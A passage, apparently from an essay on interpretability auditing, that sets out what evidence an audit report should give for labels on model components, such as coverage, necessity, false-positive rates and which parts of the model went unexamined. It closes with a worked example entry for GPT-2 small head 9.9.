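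Barez and colleagues offer more specific criteria. They suggest testing whether importance scores match the effects of real interventions, how much of a behaviour an explanation covers, and whether the result is stable across random seeds and rewordings. They also want evidence that a component is necessary, sufficient and specific, and that the explanation helps people predict what the model will do. They acknowledge that running all these tests takes a lot of resources and that the pass marks are partly arbitrary.

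An audit can be selective, because different conclusions need different evidence. For each label it relies on, a report should state:

- The exact model and checkpoint, the component, and the text on which researchers tested it.
- What activates the component and what happens afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends describing both and notes that examples of high activation provide only correlational evidence about the cause.
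- How much of the component's effect the label explains on ordinary text, and on the kinds of text that matter for the audit.
- If activity or silence counts as evidence, how often the component is active with and without the process on the audited text, and how common the process is likely to be.
- If the audit recommends removing the component, what else the removal changed and whether other components took over.
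- If the audit found nothing dangerous, which parts of the model it examined and which it did not.

It should also state which of the four tests of a role the component has passed: necessity, decodability, repair and transfer.

For head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, an entry might read: "On indirect object identification (IOI) sentences from 15 templates, this head attends to names and raises their logits. On other text, it also copies words that are not names. When researchers removed it together with heads 9.6 and 10.0, other heads largely compensated. Its false-positive rate as a sign of IOI is unknown." This entry is much longer than "name mover head", but an auditor could use it to decide which conclusions the evidence supports.
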